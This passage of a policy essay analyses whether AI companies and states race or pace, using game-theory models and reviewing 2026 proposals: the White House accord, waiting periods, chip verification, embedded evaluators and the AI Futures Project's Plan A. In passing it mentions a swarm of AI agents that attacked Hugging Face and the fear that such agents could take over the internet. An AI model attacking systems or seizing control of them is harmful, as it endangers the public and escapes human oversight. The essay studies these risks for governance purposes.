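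This result depends on patient countries earning more in the meantime than countries that both accelerate. That could happen if acceleration leads to expensive duplication or accidents. Fudenberg and Koh assume the reverse, that faster progress by both firms raises both firms' profits. AI companies' rapidly growing sales suggest that this assumption is closer to the truth, at least for companies. If so, in the RAND model, AGI being far off gives countries little reason to slow down, and their main reason would have to be fear of disaster.

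Roussel and colleagues think fear is growing. They cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* reports a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. This is good evidence that the public is worried, but weaker evidence that governments are. Roussel and colleagues also cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

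### After a breakthrough

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can pace most easily when they are level at the threshold. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, teams that know they are level take no precautions at all. The results differ, again, because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other. A follower that draws level can start pacing immediately, whereas a leader has to decide whether to let its rival catch up.

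A breakthrough can therefore end restraint by making the leader's advantage too valuable to give up. How large it has to be depends on where it leaves the leader. If both firms were below the threshold, a breakthrough might carry one of them just up to it. If they were already pacing at the threshold, the same breakthrough would carry the leader above it. These are the largest leads, measured in time at full speed, at which the leader would still wait for its rival (with g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3):

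| Hazard above the threshold | Breakthrough takes the leader up to the threshold | Breakthrough takes the leader from the threshold to above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 16 days | 5 days |
| 0.8 | 2 months | 12 days |
| 0.9 | 3.5 months | 16 days |
| 1.2 | Any lead | 24 days |

The last column is much stricter because a pause doesn't make the new system safe. The hazard continues until the threshold catches up, so the leader gives up growth and its lead while still risking disaster. Even at a hazard of 1.2, where pacing is the only stable pattern for firms that are level, a one-month breakthrough would make the leader keep racing. More patient firms would wait after larger breakthroughs. Halving the discount rate raises the limit at a hazard of 0.8 from 12 days to about four weeks.

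This result depends on the assumption that a system above the threshold is dangerous as long as it exists. If a company could switch the system off or lock it away until safety work caught up, waiting would be more attractive. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, the danger comes only from further development, so it ends once both firms stop.

In the moratorium model, a breakthrough can strengthen or weaken restraint. Suppose it gives one of two level states a capability advantage of 0.2, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 as before:

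| Cost of losing control (C) | Before the breakthrough | After the breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both pause or both race | The leader pauses and the follower races |
| 5 | Both pause or both race | Both pause |

When C is 2, the leader is likely enough to win that it no longer wants the extra risk of racing. The follower still accepts that risk because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. When C is 5, even the follower would rather pause. It no longer has to worry about pausing alone, because the leader will pause whatever the follower does. A breakthrough can thus replace a fragile balance with a secure one, but only if both states are very afraid of losing control.

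The leader could also give the follower a reason to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a pact in which the follower agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without outside enforcement, because a country that broke it would lose what it was getting. But when being ahead is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large. A breakthrough could move the gap into or out of that range.

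### Rivals who disagree about the danger

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms agree on the hazard. If they didn't, a single optimist could keep the firms from slowing down, as in the RAND game. Suppose safety advances at half speed, and one firm puts the hazard at 0.3 and the other at 0.8. The optimist races whatever its rival does. Slowing down against a firm that always races is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 1.0, so both firms race even if the higher estimate is right.

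A firm that put the hazard at 1.2 would instead slow down if it were leading at the threshold, letting the optimist catch up. With a lead of 0.1, that would take about ten weeks. After that, the optimist would set the level of danger for both, and the worried firm would lose profits by staying slow without making anyone safer. Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a significant lead follows much the same logic.

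Faster safety progress can make such disagreements harmless. At g = 0.9, racing is unstable for any hazard above 0.2, so the firms that put the hazard at 0.3 and 0.8 would both have reason to pace. A firm that put it at 0.05 would still race.

Companies may also disagree about who is dangerous. Lawfare points out that every leading AI company might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Suppose each of two firms puts the hazard at 0.3 when it is in front and at 0.8 when its rival is. Each has reason to race at g = 0.5, and a further reason to stay ahead because it thinks the world is safer that way. They can't both be right, but evidence about the general danger of AI might not change their minds, since each could accept it and still think it applied mainly to the other.

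Doubt about a rival's beliefs can do as much damage as real disagreement. The firms in *Racing to Ruin* fear a rival that will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival irrational, but a sensible company that saw almost no danger would act the same way. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Lawfare attributes this to the companies' lack of confidence that the others would follow. Some companies may also have thought the models of 2023 were safe enough, in which case they would have kept training even if they had expected their rivals to pause.

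## Agreed limits on speed and the attempts of 2026

A company that sees little danger will keep training whatever its rivals do, so appealing to its self-interest won't slow it down. A limit that binds every competitor would slow it down, and would also let worried companies wait without falling behind. In the second half of 2026, AI employees, company heads and governments published a series of proposals for coordinating on safety. Most would make AI development easier to inspect, but few would reduce what a company gains by hurrying.

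### What a limit has to specify

The drafters of a common rule would have to decide what to limit, whom to bind, how to check compliance and how to punish a breach. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that a limit could apply from the start or only after some warning sign. What the rule limits matters most, because each option leaves a company different ways to get ahead:

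| What the rule limits | How to check it | How a company could still get ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | Chip sales, location records, electricity use | Invent better algorithms |
| Size of a training run | Declarations and data-centre logs | Train a better model within the limit |
| Share of computing power spent on capability research | Audited reports of what the chips are doing | Hide some chips, or label the work as safety research |
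| Use of new models in AI research | Evaluators inside the company | Use the next-best model, or cheat on hidden chips |
| Public releases | Tests before release | Keep the best model for its own research |

Limits on releases are the easiest to enforce, but they do little about a race to automate AI research, because a company could use its new model to build the next one while waiting to release it. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that provides for a 30-day government review of powerful models before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but the industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

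The government can also act forcefully. That same month it put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market until the company had improved their security, Fortune (2026) reported. In August it reviewed a model-testing framework with several companies but refused to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. American companies also can't use secret rules to show China that they are being careful.

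A limit would be much cheaper if companies could move their chips from research to serving customers instead of switching them off. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and can't cancel about 80% of it, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. The part it can't cancel averages about $41 billion a year, which Anthropic would owe even if its chips stood idle.

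The penalty for a breach has to outweigh the time a company could gain by cheating. Suppose a company can get two months ahead by breaking the rule. If inspectors catch it, they cancel the gain and halt its research while its rivals continue. To deter cheating, the halt has to last more than two months if inspectors catch half of all breaches, and more than six months if they catch only a quarter. Fines are a weaker deterrent, because a company that expects to win a decisive race may think almost any fine is worth paying.

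### Chips, buildings and people

Most proposals for checking compliance with a limit start with chips, because advanced AI needs large amounts of computing power. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes two approaches, controlling where the chips go and changing their design so that they help enforce the rules.

Nvidia has built software that can report where its chips are. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) reports that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That may be enough to show that someone has smuggled a chip to another country, but it can't show which building the chip is in, let alone what it is computing.

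Inspectors could find that out by visiting data centres and reading their logs. Future chips might also produce cryptographic proof of how much work they had done without revealing the details. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* warns that stronger checks tend to expose more secrets. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered only three, partly because inspectors could also spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

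An AI inspector could learn even more, because the logs that prove a company is obeying the rules may also reveal how it trains its models. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) is fairly optimistic about checking some kinds of agreement, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. A limit on large training runs is easier to check because the runs happen in a few enormous buildings.

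The tools for such checks aren't ready. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), who is not an expert, concludes that a treaty to stop training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and watching them with inspectors and satellites. Satellites can help to show whether a data centre is running, but not whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Better tools would let data centres reopen for permitted work.

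As a less drastic first step, Lifland proposes that companies regularly report how much of their computing power goes to capability research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. Lifland argues that nearly every other limit depends on this reporting. For example, a rule against using a new model in research for 60 days does little if the company can run the model on unmonitored chips.

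Evaluators who work inside a company can catch things the chips can't reveal, such as a capability project that managers describe as safety work. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators access like an employee's. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have withheld some of that access to protect their trade secrets.

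### A breakthrough that needs few extra chips

None of these checks is reliable against a new algorithm. The 20,000-fold improvement in algorithms over nine years, described earlier, averages about threefold a year. If that rate continued under a fixed cap on computing power, a company could get about nine times as much out of the same chips after two years. An idea as good as the transformer, which gave a gain of about sevenfold, would provide most of that improvement at once.

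A threshold for declaring training runs has the same problem. Suppose companies must declare any run that uses more than 10²⁷ calculations. A company that became seven times as efficient could match a model trained at that threshold with about 1.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, and wouldn't have to declare the run.

A cap could even make a secret algorithm more valuable, because rivals couldn't make up for a worse one by buying more chips. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most past gains came from ideas that work better with more computing power. A cap would therefore probably slow the normal improvement in algorithms too, though it would be much less reliable against a single lucky discovery.

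Embedded evaluators might notice such a discovery early, if the company let them read its most valuable research. Otherwise, the first sign would probably be a new model's surprisingly good test results. A limit based on what models can do would apply at that point, however few chips the company had used, but the company would already have the model.

### From a statement to an accord

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by employees in July, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a limit, but did not propose one. The 1,171 signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, but they can't commit their employers to anything. The statement did not change how much a company gained from speeding up.

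The statement may have changed what the companies believe about one another. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge would help if the race is a stag hunt, in which each company would prefer to cooperate if it expected the others to do the same.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further in September. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Now he thought an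 extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk.

Under his three-step plan, companies would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also backed the call. Support from four rivals suggests that each might accept a limit that also bound the others. But none of them named a speed, so they may have had very different limits in mind.

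The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. The heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and Nvidia signed it, along with OpenAI's president. They promised four layers of controls and audits:

1. Monitoring models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team to check that the monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
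4. A committee of independent board members to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company can choose its own auditor and testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

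The accord contains no limit on speed, and Gan found that it would not slow the race. It might still prevent accidents, because an auditor could find a gap in monitoring like the one that preceded the Hugging Face break-in. But the auditors report to the company's own board, so rivals do not learn whether the company is holding back. The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn the measures into law later, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

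Six weeks later, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could help a careful company avoid another's mistake, but they don't reduce the profit from finishing first.

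### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, is the first of these documents to describe a speed limit. He proposed a law that would combine risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period and capability thresholds. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that the law would apply only to companies building the most advanced models.

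Under the waiting period, a company that had trained a much more capable model could not use it to develop the next one for perhaps 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The effect on the race would depend on a detail of the drafting that is easy to miss. Suppose a leader finishes a model that speeds up research, and a follower finishes an equally good one three months later. Treating 60 days as two months and 90 days as three:

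| Rule | Leader starts using its model | Follower starts using its model | Leader's time with faster research alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | Month 0 | Month 3 | 3 months |
| 60 days for every company's new model | Month 2 | Month 5 | 3 months |
| 60 days, but only for a model that advances the frontier | Month 2 | Month 3 | 1 month |
| 90 days, but only for a model that advances the frontier | Month 3 | Month 3 | None |

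If every company has to wait after each new model, they all reach advanced AI later but in the same order, and being first is worth as much as before. A wait triggered only by a model better than all existing ones would discourage a rush much more, because the leader would lose some or all of its head start. But this rule would require an agency that could compare companies' unreleased models. Otherwise, a follower might wait for no reason, or a leader might wrongly claim that a rival had got there first.

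Anthropic is already trying a 14-day wait. It is closer to the second version, because it covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". But a voluntary wait slows only the company that adopts it, and two weeks is very short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that the wait is hopelessly inadequate. Häggström considers it optimistic to assume that six more generations of models would separate the start of self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability, but even then, 14-day waits would add only 12 weeks.

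Longer waits might not add much more delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the rule to the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse. The result depends on the forecasting model's assumptions, but 126 days is far less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for.

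Amodei's capability thresholds could have a much larger effect. A company could not train or use a model above a threshold until its safety measures had improved to match. The quickest way to get ahead would then be to finish the safety work first, so some of the competition over speed would become competition over safety. The rule would also apply to a company that reached the threshold through an unexpected algorithm. Amodei prefers such thresholds to caps on computing power and would let a government agency set them. But he proposed no values, and a threshold set too high would never slow anyone down.

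The plan also depends on tests that companies can't game. Thezvi doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a reluctant company couldn't easily satisfy on paper. Others consider the plan too weak in principle. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A ban that everyone obeyed would leave nothing to race for, but an American law alone would still let developers in other countries build superintelligent AI.

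### Objections within the United States

Trump's main objection to strict rules is that China could catch up while American companies waited, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

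Trump's objection is serious because an American law can't slow a Chinese company, but how much it should count depends on the length of the delay. Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. If that gap lasted, American companies would still be ahead after the four-month delay that Gould and Bostock estimate. They would lose their lead after a delay of a year or two, unless China also slowed down or fell further behind.

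Axios reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors. The suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic had one of the two strongest public models when its chief executive published the plan, and a rule that slowed everyone equally would preserve its position. Large companies can also afford auditors more easily than small ones. But the plan exempts smaller companies, and its waiting period would burden the leader most if it applied only to models that advance the frontier. Anthropic could support that version to show that it is not protecting its lead.

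Companies that agreed on a speed limit without the government might break competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, and a good motive may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem. AI companies would be making a similar argument if they defended an agreement to delay their models by saying that competition made them careless.

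Such agreements have also gone wrong. In 1969 the US government accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay devices that reduced air pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. AI companies could similarly use a safety agreement to put off an expensive new product or safety measure.

Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A law would avoid most of this problem, because companies are allowed to lobby for one together and obeying it would not count as a private agreement. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 (Parekh 2026, in *AI*), but Trump could veto any bill they passed.

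### Building a lead first

Some people would rather widen the American lead over China now and use it for safety later. Amodei would block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres, and better protect models from theft and distillation. He argues that a larger lead would give American companies room to be careful. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want to extend the lead, partly to give the United States more leverage in negotiations. They are not sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm, so they would first define when automated research becomes dangerous, and only then push companies to move resources away from the riskiest work.

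Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this strategy some support, since a leader with a larger lead takes more care. But a country can be far ahead while its leading companies are close together. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead of China and the leading American companies are within three months of one another. If Anthropic alone waited four months, it would still be ahead of China but behind OpenAI and Google, and export controls would not protect it from those two. A national lead gives the American companies time for safety only if a common rule makes them use it that way. Without such a rule, they would probably use the time to race one another.

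The controls may also make a later agreement harder. China would have reason to see a limit as a way to keep it permanently behind, much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who has opposed Amodei on China all year, has argued that the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. If he is right, they gain time now but weaken the chip records and other controls that a future agreement would rely on. Still, the current controls are one of the few measures in these plans that the United States could enforce without waiting for China.

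### What China and the United States have agreed

China has asked for more international cooperation on AI, which is different from asking for a speed limit. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned against letting a few countries and companies monopolise the technology. In 2026 China's top diplomat told reporters that Beijing was "accelerating the establishment" of such a body, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. The Trump administration has been hostile to this approach. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

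The two governments have agreed on narrower matters. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it wouldn't require either to slow down or to reveal what its companies are training.

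A more ambitious agreement could require each country to declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. War on the Rocks examines such a deal, which would give both sides warning without limiting what either could build. The United States and China would be most likely to accept it if neither were sure that a lead would last. A government that expected to win permanently would prefer secrecy, so a major breakthrough could end the agreement just when the other side most needed a warning.

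### The AI Futures Project's Plan A

The most detailed proposal of 2026 is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July. It is a story about what the group thinks governments should do, which it calls Plan A. In the story, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, just before AI can fully automate its own research. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」* (2026) sets out the stages:

| Period | What happens in Plan A |
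|---|---|
| 2029 | The two countries pause the development of new models but keep using existing ones |
| By 2030 | Most of the world's countries join a consortium that manages AI development |
| 2030–2035 | AI stays at about the level of the best human experts, and takes over roughly 85% of work |
| 2035–2039 | The limit remains while researchers learn to build AI they can trust |
| From 2040 | Governments relax the limit and allow superintelligence |

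The rules for chips are much stricter than in any of the other plans. Factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections. Developers would publish the size of their training runs and prove that they were running the software they claimed. Eventually, either China or the United States could halt the chips remotely at any time, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The post answers the charge of "global surveillance" by comparing these rules to American controls on addictive medicines, which also require registration, inspections and records of sales. The comparison makes the paperwork look manageable, but governments would find it hardest to accept a rival's power to shut down their chips, and no country gives a rival that power over its medicines.

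Of the proposals, Plan A would most change what a company gains from speeding up. All AI research would be public, so a company that made a breakthrough could not keep it to itself. Bostrom worries that openness would bring many rivals level just before the finish, but this matters less under Plan A because the limit would stop them all from going further. Publication would also help reveal new algorithms, which chip records do not show, because researchers everywhere could recognise their importance. A secret project could still use the published ideas without revealing its own, so inspectors would have to find its chips.

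The main technical weakness is that capability research could speed up suddenly if the deal collapsed. Data centres would keep growing during the slowdown, and Tom Davidson calls the extra computing power "dry tinder", according to a list of suggestions for further work on *Plan A*. If a country had been using 5% of its chips for capability research, it could multiply that research twentyfold by switching the rest over. The list also suggests limiting chips instead of algorithms, which would leave fewer chips to switch and be easier to enforce. *Plan A* itself relies on deterrence. Each side could destroy the other's computing power, so neither could expect to keep an advantage gained by cheating.

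The political obstacles are larger. Semafor compares the plan to "a fairy tale" in which world leaders set aside greed and personal interest. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that its supporters still think a deal is necessary because China would carry on if the United States slowed down alone. They could be right and still fail to get a deal, since the two countries have so far agreed on little more than a hotline. The date is also a problem, because the deal works only if it comes before AI can do the research by itself. The AI Futures Project chose 2029 to make the story concrete and wants governments to act sooner.
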